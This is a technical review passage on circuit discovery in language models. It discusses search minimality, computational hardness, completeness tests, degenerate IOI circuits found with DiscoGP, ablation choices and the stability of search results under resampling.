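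A second pass can help because an edge that had to stay early in the search may become removable after later deletions. Suppose three edges contribute 0.6, −0.4 and 1.8 to a model's total score of 2, and a circuit passes if its score is within 0.5 of that total. The search tries deleting the edges in that order. Deleting the first would leave 1.4, which fails, so it stays. Deleting the second leaves 2.4, which passes. Deleting the third would then leave 0.6, which fails, so it stays. On the second pass, deleting the first edge leaves 1.8, which passes, so the circuit shrinks from two edges to one.

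ACDC also makes a single pass, but its threshold limits only how much each deletion raises the KL divergence, and these small rises can accumulate. If 30,000 deletions each raised the divergence by 0.0001 and stayed under the threshold, the final circuit's divergence from the model would be 3. Hadad and colleagues' algorithms avoid this by comparing every candidate with the full model, so the circuit they return always passes that comparison.

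### A search that stops too early

A locally minimal circuit can be far from subset-minimal. For example, if three edges, $a$, $b$ and $c$, contribute +2, +2 and −2, the full model scores 2. A circuit is faithful here if its total is within 0.5 of 2.

| Edges kept | Total | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 2 | Yes |
| $a$, $b$ | 4 | No |
| $a$, $c$ | 0 | No |
| $b$, $c$ | 0 | No |
| $a$ | 2 | Yes |
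| $b$ | 2 | Yes |
| $c$ | −2 | No |
| None | 0 | No |

All three greedy searches return all three edges, whatever order they use, because deleting any one edge fails. Edge $a$ alone matches the full model exactly, but reaching it requires deleting $b$ and $c$ together, and the searches test only one edge at a time. The resulting circuit is three times as large as necessary, yet it passes the usual check for superfluous edges.

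The smallest circuit isn't unique here either, since $b$ does just as well as $a$ and the two don't overlap. Even a perfect search would have to choose between them arbitrarily, and the researcher couldn't tell from the result's size that another circuit of the same size exists.

Testing pairs of edges as well as single ones would solve this example. But if two edges of −1 replaced the edge of −2, every pair would fail too, and only a search that tried deleting three edges at once would succeed. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges and 5.7 trillion triples, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

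Hadad and colleagues use the same structure to prove that greedy searches can miss subset-minimal circuits. Their network has three hidden units that contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output for inputs between 0 and 1. They add more cancelling pairs to get an infinite family of networks. Something similar could easily happen in GPT-2 small, where the negative name movers oppose the name movers. A search that scores circuits by how closely they match the model's logit difference might keep both a name mover and a negative name mover because removing either one alone would change that difference.

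### When one pass is enough

Greedy searches go wrong in these examples because adding an edge can turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. Edge $a$ alone passes the faithfulness test, but $a$ and $b$ together fail it. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful. They prove that a single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit when the test is monotonic.

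To prove this, suppose the search kept an edge because deleting it made the circuit fail. The search may have deleted other edges afterwards, so the final circuit may be smaller than the one in which it tested that edge. If the final circuit still worked without the edge, then by monotonicity the larger circuit would also have worked without it, which contradicts the test. The same reasoning applies to deleting several edges at once.

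The test in the ten-edge example is monotonic because no edge lowers the score and any score above the requirement passes. Tests that require a close match to the model generally aren't monotonic. Hadad and colleagues construct a monotonic test by requiring the circuit to agree with the model across whole ranges of inputs and replacement signals, provided the ranges meet certain conditions.

Monotonicity also makes it easier to search for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set, since otherwise the removal would leave the circuit intact and the behaviour would continue. Suppose a model needs part $c$ and also needs either $a$ or $b$. The blocking sets are $\{c\}$, $\{a, b\}$ and any larger set that contains one of these. The smallest sets that contain a part from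 every blocking set are $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, which are exactly the smallest circuits.

Hadad and colleagues describe an algorithm for finding a smallest circuit. It removes each part on its own, then every pair, then every triple, and records the combinations whose removal breaks the model. A standard solver then finds the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from each recorded combination. Any faithful circuit must also include at least one part from each combination, so none can be smaller than this set. If the set passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit.

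One experiment used 50 images of handwritten digits and a network with about 30 components, and checked combinations of up to three. The single-pass search sometimes found a circuit as small as the lower bound, which proves that it couldn't have been smaller. Binary search was fastest but left larger circuits. A network with 30 components has only about 4,500 combinations to check, whereas GPT-2 small has trillions, so researchers have no comparable way to measure how far a circuit is from the smallest at that scale.

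### How hard the problem is in general

A better algorithm might need less computation, but Adolfi and colleagues give strong reasons to doubt that one exists for networks in general. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat single neurons as the parts of a circuit. Their basic problem is to take a network, one input and a size limit, and find a circuit within that limit that gives the network's output on that input when all other neurons are set to zero.

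This problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which they believe is harder still. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on all inputs requires showing that it fails on none of them.

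Adolfi and colleagues then examine several ways around the difficulty, and most of them fail:

- Restricting attention to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the hardness.
- No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest size as the researcher likes in proportional terms.
- Algorithms that use randomness or accept occasional mistakes don't help either, under the three definitions they consider.
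- Counting the circuits that reproduce an output is also intractable (#P-complete), even for one input.

These results rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The last result matters for circuit degeneracy because it rules out an efficient general method for counting a behaviour's circuits. Méloux and colleagues could count circuits only because their networks were tiny.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easier, since the binary search does it in polynomial time. Researchers can also test whether a behaviour survives every combination of removals from a small chosen set. For ten neurons that means at most 1,023 combinations, however large the network is. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when there is no size limit, so it isn't known whether the trap in the three-edge example affects every fast method or only greedy searches.

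Hardness results describe the worst case, and the networks that make a problem hard may be very different from trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but think experiments so far suggest that the problem isn't easy for trained networks either. That evidence is fairly weak, because a search method can do badly on an easy problem. The results also don't directly cover the graph of attention heads and MLPs used in most work on GPT-2 small, although they are relevant to searches for individual neurons inside a language model's MLPs. They rule out a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, but there could still be methods that usually find small circuits in the networks people care about, without proving that no smaller circuit exists.

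### Testing published circuits for unnecessary edges

Before most of this theory appeared, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether well-known circuits contain edges they don't need. They tested six. Two were synthetic circuits in networks that researchers had compiled from a program, so the right answer was known. The other four were circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained models:

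- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small
- a "greater-than" circuit in the same model, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence
- a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation.

For each edge $e$ in a circuit $C$, they measured how much the circuit's score $s$ changes on average when the edge goes:

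$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C) - s(C \setminus \{e\})\,\big|$$

Removing an edge almost never has exactly zero effect, so they needed a standard for what counts as negligible. They added a random path from the model's input to its output to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times to measure the effects of removing edges that almost certainly play no role. They counted a circuit edge as unnecessary if they could reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that its effect exceeded more than 90% of these reference effects. They made the 5% level stricter to account for the number of edges tested.

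The two synthetic circuits passed, as did the induction and documentation circuits, which come from very small models. Both GPT-2 small circuits, IOI and greater-than, failed. Shi and colleagues then deleted edges from these two, starting with the least important, and could remove about 20% from IOI and about 50% from greater-than without noticeably reducing faithfulness. On IOI, faithfulness went up and down as they removed more edges, which is direct evidence that the test isn't monotonic for that circuit. They link this to heads such as the negative name movers.

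Passing the test is weak evidence that a circuit is minimal, because the reference edges have effects close to zero and an edge needs only a slightly larger effect to pass. Shi and colleagues could remove a few edges from the documentation circuit without harm even though it had passed. The test also removes edges one at a time, so it is a statistical version of local minimality and would not detect the problem in the three-edge example.

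Adolfi and colleagues later offered an explanation for surplus edges like these. Algorithms such as ACDC run in polynomial time and remove one component at a time, so they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many unnecessary components. This explains the results of automated searches well, but it fits Shi and colleagues' results less well because people had found those circuits by hand. Another likely reason for the surplus edges in the IOI circuit is that Wang and colleagues deliberately included some heads that the circuit works without.

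### Small circuits and backups

Wang and colleagues wanted their IOI circuit to contain the backup name movers, so they designed tests that disable parts of the circuit in combination. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

$$\big|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

is small for every choice of $K$.

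Suppose a main head gives "Mary" a score of 3, and a backup head gives it 2, but only when the main head is missing. A circuit with just the main head is perfectly faithful. But removing a set $K$ that contains the main head drops the circuit's score to 0 and the model's only to 2, so the circuit fails the completeness test. Adding the backup head fixes this, but the larger circuit is not locally minimal, because removing the backup while the main head is present changes nothing.

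To avoid rejecting backups, Wang and colleagues use a different definition of minimality. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$\big|\,F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\,\big|$$

is large. The backup passes because, once the main head is gone, removing the backup lowers the score from 2 to 0. "Minimal" in this sense means that every head matters in some situation. It doesn't mean that the circuit is small, and a circuit can meet this definition while failing all four of Hadad and colleagues' versions. That may be part of why the IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' test, although the test examined edges rather than heads and they didn't check how many of the surplus edges belong to backups.

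Checking every $K$ also takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier concerns that such samples may give unreliable results, and they prefer to delete the whole circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by a separate group, takes the same approach.

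The damage from deleting a circuit can also be a poor guide to how much of the mechanism it contains. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, Shi and colleagues found that replacing only the circuit's signals with those from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing signals throughout the model. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead.

### Why searches miss some edges

Chen, Yang and colleagues trace the conflict between small and complete circuits to the way edges combine at the component that receives them. They describe three arrangements, which they call gates. For a component $B$ with inputs from $A_1$ and $A_2$:

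- In an **AND** gate, $B$ affects the output only if both inputs are present.
- In an **OR** gate, either input is enough.
- In an **ADDER** gate, each input adds its own contribution.

The edges a search finds depend on which run it starts from. Most methods use noising, which starts with a normal run and replaces signals with corrupted ones. Denoising starts with a run on the corrupted prompt and restores normal signals.

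| Gate | Effect of corrupting one input in a normal run | Effect of restoring one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large | None |
| OR | None | Large |
| ADDER | Partial | Partial |

Noising therefore finds all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but can miss one or both edges of an OR gate. When ACDC reaches an OR gate, it corrupts the first input and deletes that edge because the output doesn't change. It then corrupts the second input, which now matters because the first is gone, and keeps that edge. Which edge survives depends on the order in which ACDC visits them. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one, depending on the initial settings of its mask. EAP scores every edge with all the others still in place, so both edges look useless and it can miss the gate altogether. Denoising finds whole OR gates but only part of an AND gate, or none of it.

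The smallest faithful circuit therefore needs only one edge from each OR gate. If a model had ten OR gates with two inputs each, there would be 2^10, or 1,024, faithful circuits of the same size. A single run would return one of them, and a run with a different order might return another.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also conclude that the smallest complete circuit needs all the edges of each OR gate but only one edge from each AND gate. This follows from defining completeness by deletion, because although an AND gate uses both inputs, removing one is enough to disable it. A circuit can therefore pass a deletion test while lacking half of a mechanism that the model uses. But it would fail a faithfulness test, so a circuit has to pass both tests to contain all the edges of both kinds of gate.

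They claim that the smallest faithful circuit must include every edge of an ADDER gate, but this isn't true when contributions can cancel. For example, edges contributing +2, +2 and −2 form an ADDER gate, and a single +2 edge reproduces its output exactly. The claim also fails if the test is accuracy and the model has a surplus, as in the ten-edge example. So OR gates are not the only source of multiple minimal circuits.

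To recover the missing edges, Chen, Yang and colleagues run noising and denoising together. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits need about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would contain many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacked, and these would be mislabelled as AND.

Chen, Yang and colleagues applied this method to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning in GPT-2 small, on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting the combined circuits harmed the model more than deleting noising circuits of the same size. The gap was widest for EAP, as expected if EAP misses OR gates entirely. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so an ordinary faithfulness score does not favour the more complete one. The researchers accept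 that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

The combined method also made repeated searches agree more. Each search was run with 30 random seeds, and the resulting circuits were compared by counting the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method reduced this number by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. A reduction of 90 means that the two circuits shared about 45 more edges, or 4.5% of each circuit. This supports the idea that an arbitrary choice among OR edges causes some of the variation, but the figures are reductions, so they don't show how much variation was left.

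Chen, Yang and colleagues matched the gates that ACDC found to the IOI heads. They found that AND gates typically received edges from heads with different functions, while the edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function. Two minimal circuits that differ only in which OR edge they keep would then carry out the same steps with different parts.

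## Searching on purpose for a second circuit

A search that returns one small circuit gives no sign of how many others exist, and running it again may or may not turn up a different one. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a second circuit directly. They repeat the search with a penalty on edges that an earlier circuit already uses, a method they call Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion. ("Sheaf" is their word for a standalone circuit.)

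### A penalty on used edges

The method extends DiscoGP, which comes from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the model's weights stay fixed and training adjusts one number per edge, $l_e$. This number determines how likely the edge is to be switched on. At each training step, DiscoGP computes

$$s_e = \sigma\big((l_e + \varepsilon_e)/\tau\big)$$

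and switches the edge on if $s_e$ is above 0.5. Here $\varepsilon_e$ is fresh random noise from a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve centred on 0), $\tau$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, the probability that the edge is on works out at exactly $\sigma(l_e)$. That is 50% when $l_e$ is 0, about 95% when it is 3, and about 5% when it is −3.

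A hard switch is either off or on, so a tiny change in $l_e$ almost never flips it, and the gradient is almost always zero. To train the switches anyway, DiscoGP runs the model with hard switches but calculates the gradients as if each switch had the intermediate value $s_e$.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{fidelity} + \lambda_s \times \text{sparsity} + \lambda_c \times \text{completeness} + \lambda_o \times \text{overlap}$$

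- The fidelity term is $-\sum_x \log p_C(\hat{y} \mid x)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the full model's answer to prompt $x$ and $p_C$ is the probability the circuit gives it. It is small when the circuit agrees with the model.
- The sparsity term is $\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} \sigma(l_e)$, the expected share of all edges that are on.
- The completeness term concerns the complement, which is the network made of all the edges the circuit leaves out. It is the cross-entropy between the complement's answers and an even split over the possible answers. With two possible answers, it is 0.69 if the complement gives each a probability of 50%, and 1.20 if it gives either one 90%.
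- The overlap term is $\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$, where $R$ is the set of edges already in use. Chen and colleagues added this term; the other three come from DiscoGP.

The overlap term has the same form as the sparsity term but covers only the edges in $R$, so it increases the penalty on those edges. If $\lambda_o$ were four times $\lambda_s$, the penalty on an edge in $R$ would be five times that on any other edge. The search can still keep an edge in $R$ if dropping it would worsen the other terms enough.

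### Two circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues report two circuits for IOI, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share on average

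$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}491} \approx 46$$

edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The standard deviation is about 6.5 edges, so 96 is roughly twice the chance level and far outside what random selection would produce. The two circuits are very different, but they are not unrelated.

The pair also seems to be an extreme case. A figure caption describes it as the pair with the least overlap, and neither circuit appears in the series of 20 that the same researchers list separately. The first two circuits in that series share 213 of 1,654 edges (12.9%), while the first two found without the penalty share 292 of 1,576 (18.5%). The penalty reduces overlap, but usually not as much as it did for A and B.

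The results are similar on other tasks. In the anaphor tasks, the model must choose the right pronoun, such as "herself" rather than "himself" after "Margaret is describing". In the noun tasks, it must choose the noun form that agrees with the word before it, such as "eyes" rather than "eye" after "This woman sees these".

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Edge overlap | Node overlap | Edge overlap without the penalty |
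|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 18.5% |
| Anaphor, gender | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 62.1% | 21.0% |
| Anaphor, number | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 61.4% | 21.1% |
| Noun | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 55.3% | 22.8% |
| Noun, irregular | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 49.0% | 19.7% |
| Noun with adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 67.2% | 23.5% |
| Irregular noun with adjective | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 71.8% | 25.9% |
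| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 93.0% | 21.3% |

On all six grammar tasks, the second circuit is a little less accurate than the first, so avoiding the first circuit's edges may slightly reduce accuracy.

The node figures show that the circuits mostly contain the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. Much of this node overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit uses most of the model's nodes. The IOI circuits use 68% and 73% of them, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by 54%, compared with the observed 64%. The edges that A and B share are mostly in the early layers.

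Low edge overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job. Yu and colleagues found overlaps of 15–21% between circuits for different grammar tasks, without using any penalty. Two circuits for the same task overlap by about 20–26% without the penalty and 5–8% with it. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different settings. But it suggests that many of the edges shared by two ordinary runs aren't specific to the task, and that the penalty can make two circuits for the same task less alike than circuits for different tasks.

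### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task, with and without the penalty. On IOI, the penalised circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, with a lowest accuracy of 98.8%.

| Number of IOI circuits | Edges common to all, without penalty | Edges common to all, with penalty | Edges in at least one, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 292 | 213 | 1,654 |
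| 5 | 64 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 32 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 15 | 28 | 13 | 6,504 |
| 20 | 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

After 20 runs, 11 of the 7,382 edges (0.15%) are common to all the circuits. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But the percentage has to fall as more runs add edges to the total, even if every circuit contains the same core. The number of common edges is more informative. It fell to 11 with the sixteenth circuit and stayed there for the last four.

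Eleven shared edges is also far more than chance would produce. On average, three random circuits of this size would share fewer than one edge, and 20 would share practically none. Twenty random circuits would also cover about 14,300 different edges, nearly twice as many as the real ones did. The search seems to draw repeatedly on a limited pool of useful edges and to pick a few of them every time. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared edges may be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", which fits poorly with their main conclusion.

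The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, where all 20 penalised IOI circuits shared 39 edges. Those circuits averaged only 80% accuracy, so they are weaker examples of circuits that do the task.

### Three edges that do most of the work

To look for a core, Chen and colleagues took the edges common to their IOI circuits, kept those on a path from input to output, and ran them with everything else at zero. The 11 edges still gave over 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search among the 11 then found three edges that reach 86.7% by themselves:

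1. from the input to the MLP in layer 0
2. from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

The three edges form a single chain. If any one is missing, nothing about the prompt can reach the output, so the circuit is subset-minimal. The model may still contain a smaller circuit, because the exhaustive search covered only 11 edges.

The researchers also removed these edges from the circuits they had already found and from the full model:

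| What is left running | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| The three edges alone | 86.7% |
| The 20 penalised circuits, on average | 99.6% |
| The same circuits without the three edges | 52.3% |
| The full model without any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| The full model without any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| The full model without all three | 31.2% |

Guessing between two names gives 50% accuracy, so the circuits perform close to chance without the three edges. The other 900 or so edges can raise accuracy from 86.7% to almost 100%, but they can't do the task by themselves. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the start, DiscoGP found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

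Circuits with low overlap can therefore still share a core. If two circuits of 1,000 edges had only these three edges in common, their overlap would be 0.15%, and both would stop working without them. The 20 circuits look more like one short chain with 20 different sets of supporting edges than like 20 ways of doing IOI.

### Is anything indispensable?

Chen and colleagues still conclude that no edge is indispensable. One of their arguments is that removing any one of the three edges barely harms the full model's performance. That is true, but the full model has more than 32,000 other edges that can compensate, so the result doesn't show that a small standalone circuit could work without that edge.

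The results for two edges are also hard to explain. Removing the second edge lowers accuracy from almost 100% to about 31%, even though removing the first has already broken the chain. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, removing the edge from the layer 0 MLP into that head can matter only through what the head sends to the MLP in its own layer and to layer 11. It would be surprising if that alone broke the model. Chen and colleagues don't offer a mechanism, and someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

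An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing. The damaged model picks the repeated name, which is wrong, on the other 69% of prompts, so it still distinguishes the two names. Information about the answer has therefore survived, although the paper calls this accuracy near chance.

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits on ABBA and BABA prompts separately. For each pattern, they found good circuits that lack the three edges and use less than 3.5% of all edges. They infer that the core only seems indispensable because IOI combines two tasks.

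Separating the patterns makes the task much easier, though. The answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second name in BABA prompts. A circuit trained only on ABBA prompts can always be right by favouring the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. On a mixture of the two patterns, this shortcut is right only half the time. The circuits without the core may therefore solve two simpler tasks instead of IOI. Running the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts would help settle this, since a circuit that relied on name order would get nearly all of them wrong.

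The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The full model can lose any one of the three edges, but every circuit that Chen and colleagues found to work well on the mixed task includes all three.

### Why the rest of the model fails without circuit A

The complement of circuit A has 31,333 edges, including 1,193 (93%) of B's 1,289. It scores only 46.2%, although B alone gets a perfect score. B's complement scores 45.8%.

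The most obvious explanation is that the missing 7% matters. A's complement lacks the 96 edges that A and B share, which probably include the three-edge chain. Removing three edges reduced the 20 circuits to guessing, so removing 96 could easily do the same to B.

The complement also contains 30,140 edges that are in neither circuit. These carry zeros when B runs alone, but in the complement they are active and send signals into B's heads and MLPs. Some of these signals may favour the wrong name or change where a head attends, much as the negative edge spoiled the complement in the earlier eleven-edge example.

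Finally, DiscoGP's completeness term rewards the search for choosing edges whose removal leaves the rest of the model (the complement) assigning similar probabilities to the answers. Those edges may do the task, but they may also keep the other components in balance. A complement that scores close to 50% therefore isn't independent evidence that the circuit contains the whole mechanism, because the search was selecting for that score.

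A researcher could distinguish between the first two explanations by running B without the 96 shared edges. If B fails, their absence is enough to explain the result. If B still works, the extra edges in A's complement must be interfering. In either case, A and B can't both be complete, meaning that they contain everything that contributes to the behaviour, although both pass the deletion test.

### A negative name mover that gives the right answer

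Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary" in the intact model. Yet a chain through this head alone picks "Mary" 86.7% of the time, which seems paradoxical.

The wiring may explain this. A head's attention scores come from comparing queries with keys, but the three-edge circuit only connects the head's value input. Its query and key inputs are zero, so every position gets the same score and the head attends equally to all the tokens so far. The prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so "Mary", which occurs once, gets 1/14 of the attention, and "John", which occurs twice, gets 2/14.

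If the head lowers a word's score in proportion to the attention the word receives, "John" loses about twice as much as "Mary", which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. The order of the names makes no difference, so the mechanism works on both ABBA and BABA prompts. It would fail when the head suppresses one name much more strongly than another, which could account for some of the errors.

Chen and colleagues don't report testing this explanation, but it would be easy to check. If it is right, the three-edge circuit should lose most of its preference when a prompt mentions both names twice.

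The head normally attends mostly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely. If the explanation is right, it helps in this circuit only because zero ablation has removed the signals that determine where it attends, so the circuit works by a method that the intact model probably doesn't use.

The circuit probably wouldn't write "Mary" either. It lowers the scores of words that have already appeared, which leaves thousands of unrelated words ahead of both names. It passes because accuracy compares only "Mary" with "John". Yu and colleagues defend that measure by arguing that a circuit need only preserve the task, and that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises it for losing unrelated abilities. Their argument is reasonable for a circuit that really completes the sentence, but the measure seems too lenient here.

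### Does zero ablation distort the results?

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it puts the model in states it never otherwise enters, and head 10.7 attending equally to every token looks like an example. A circuit may work in such a state for reasons that don't apply to the intact model.

Yu and colleagues reject this objection and argue that the alternatives are too lenient. They measured the cosine similarity between each edge's signal before and after replacement, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. On IOI, it averaged 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for values from corrupted prompts, compared with 0.597 for values from a completely different sentence. An edge that researchers count as removed may therefore carry almost the same signal as before. They also ran an ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges and set the rest to zero. It scored 51.6% on IOI,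 while a DiscoGP circuit with 2.97% of the edges scored 100%.

These results show that ordinary circuits depend on signals from outside. But a corrupted prompt is meant to preserve everything except the crucial information, so high similarity is expected if it works as intended. The small part that changes could be the part that identifies the name. Also, the fact that one method is lenient doesn't make the states created by another realistic. Yu and colleagues make a good case that a circuit should work alone if researchers want to call it self-contained, but they don't show that a circuit that works alone does the same thing inside the model.

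The objection weakens the inference that Chen and colleagues' standalone circuits reflect mechanisms the model normally uses. It doesn't rule out circuit degeneracy in general, since they also found dissimilar circuits with methods that use corrupted prompts.

### Does training a mask create the circuit?

The search may also build a behaviour rather than find one. DiscoGP adjusts more than 32,000 switches until the remaining network gives the desired answers. Choosing 1,000 of 32,491 edges takes about 6,400 bits of information, in principle enough to record the correct answers to thousands of two-choice prompts.

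Testing on new prompts guards against this kind of memorisation, and Yu and colleagues report accuracy on separate test prompts. But such testing doesn't rule out that the mask has assembled a new general rule from parts the model uses for something else. Penalising the word that occurs more often is such a rule, and it would work just as well on new prompts.

In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues used masks to find subnetworks that classify images well in large image networks whose weights were random and untrained. *Break It Down* (2023), which uses masks to look for subnetworks responsible for parts of a task, treats this finding as a serious threat to its own interpretation. If masks gave the same results on a random network, the subnetworks would reveal little about what the original model had learned. The study therefore repeats its mask training on randomly initialised models as a control.

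Chen and colleagues report no such control. For IOI, the control would be to run the same search, with the same limit on edges, on GPT-2 small with random weights and measure how accurate the circuits are. If the search also found several accurate circuits with little overlap in the random network, we would learn little about how the trained model does IOI from finding such circuits in it.

The three-edge circuit is less open to this suspicion in one respect. Picking three edges out of 32,491 takes only about 42 bits, far too few to encode a complicated rule, so most of what the circuit does must come from the model's weights. The trained head evidently tends to suppress words it attends to. But the search may still have used that tendency in a new way, and a control with random weights couldn't detect this, because the random network wouldn't have the tendency.

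Training a mask on the opposite task would test this more directly. The researcher would keep GPT-2 small's trained weights but reward circuits for choosing "John", the wrong answer, which the full model almost never chooses. If the search found small circuits that reliably chose "John", that would show it can produce behaviours the full model doesn't have. This outcome is plausible, because removing just two edges from the full model was enough to make it prefer "John" on more than two thirds of prompts.

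## Repeating the search with fresh samples and other settings

Most researchers run a search once and report the circuit it returns. Before deciding what that circuit means, they should check whether the search would return it again. They can repeat the search with one thing changed, such as the prompts or the ablation method, and measure the overlap between the circuits. Ten runs give 45 pairs of circuits, and their average overlap measures how repeatable the search is.

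But a high average doesn't show that the circuit is unique. In the ten-edge example, a search that always tries the edges in the same order returns edges 6 to 10 every time, although the model has 251 other minimal circuits. A low average is also ambiguous, because the circuits may differ through random error or because the model contains real alternatives.

### Changing only the prompts

Most search methods score an edge by averaging over a sample of prompts, so Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that needs a measure of uncertainty. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of ablating single edges on single prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they estimated the same effects with EAP, the standard deviation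 often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. An edge that scores twice the cutoff is then almost certain to stay in the circuit, but edges within a few percent of the cutoff can enter or leave it with each new sample.

Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they changed only the names in their IOI prompts. The overlap between EAP circuits fell as they kept more edges, probably because the top few edges stand out in any sample, while those further down have similar scores and easily change rank.

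Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They varied the prompts in three ways:

- **Bootstrapping.** They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all.
- **New datasets.** They generated fresh prompts with the same generator.
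- **Paraphrasing.** They reworded the prompts, except on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts were too simple.

Their averages aren't directly comparable because the paraphrasing average leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task with some of the worst circuits. The last two columns below cover only the five combinations of model and task that all three designs share. "Disagreement" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

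| Design | Overlap, as reported | Disagreement, as reported | Overlap, five shared cases | Disagreement, five shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 56% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| New datasets | 79% | 30% | 75% | 16% |
| Paraphrasing | 80% | 15% | 80% | 15% |

Bootstrapping gives the least stable circuits, which is surprising because a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a fresh sample of the same size. Bootstrapping and new datasets should therefore produce about the same variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in wording, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. The designs probably differ in some other way, such as the size or source of the datasets. On IOI, circuits in the base Llama model disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under bootstrapping and 15% with new datasets,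 a gap that seems far too large for resampling alone to explain.

A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts doesn't reproduce the behaviour, so the low overlap between such circuits (34–39% for the two Llama models) is not evidence of circuit degeneracy. GPT-2 small provides better evidence, because its bootstrapped IOI circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Those circuits overlapped by 67%. With these settings an IOI circuit has about 20 edges, so two circuits typically share 16 edges and each has four that the other lacks. On subject–verb agreement the overlap was 100%, but the circuits there seem to consist of a single edge, so they had little opportunity to differ.

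### A steadier way to score edges

Part of the variation comes from the scoring formula rather than the prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose replacing EAP-IG with CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which takes about as much compute to run.

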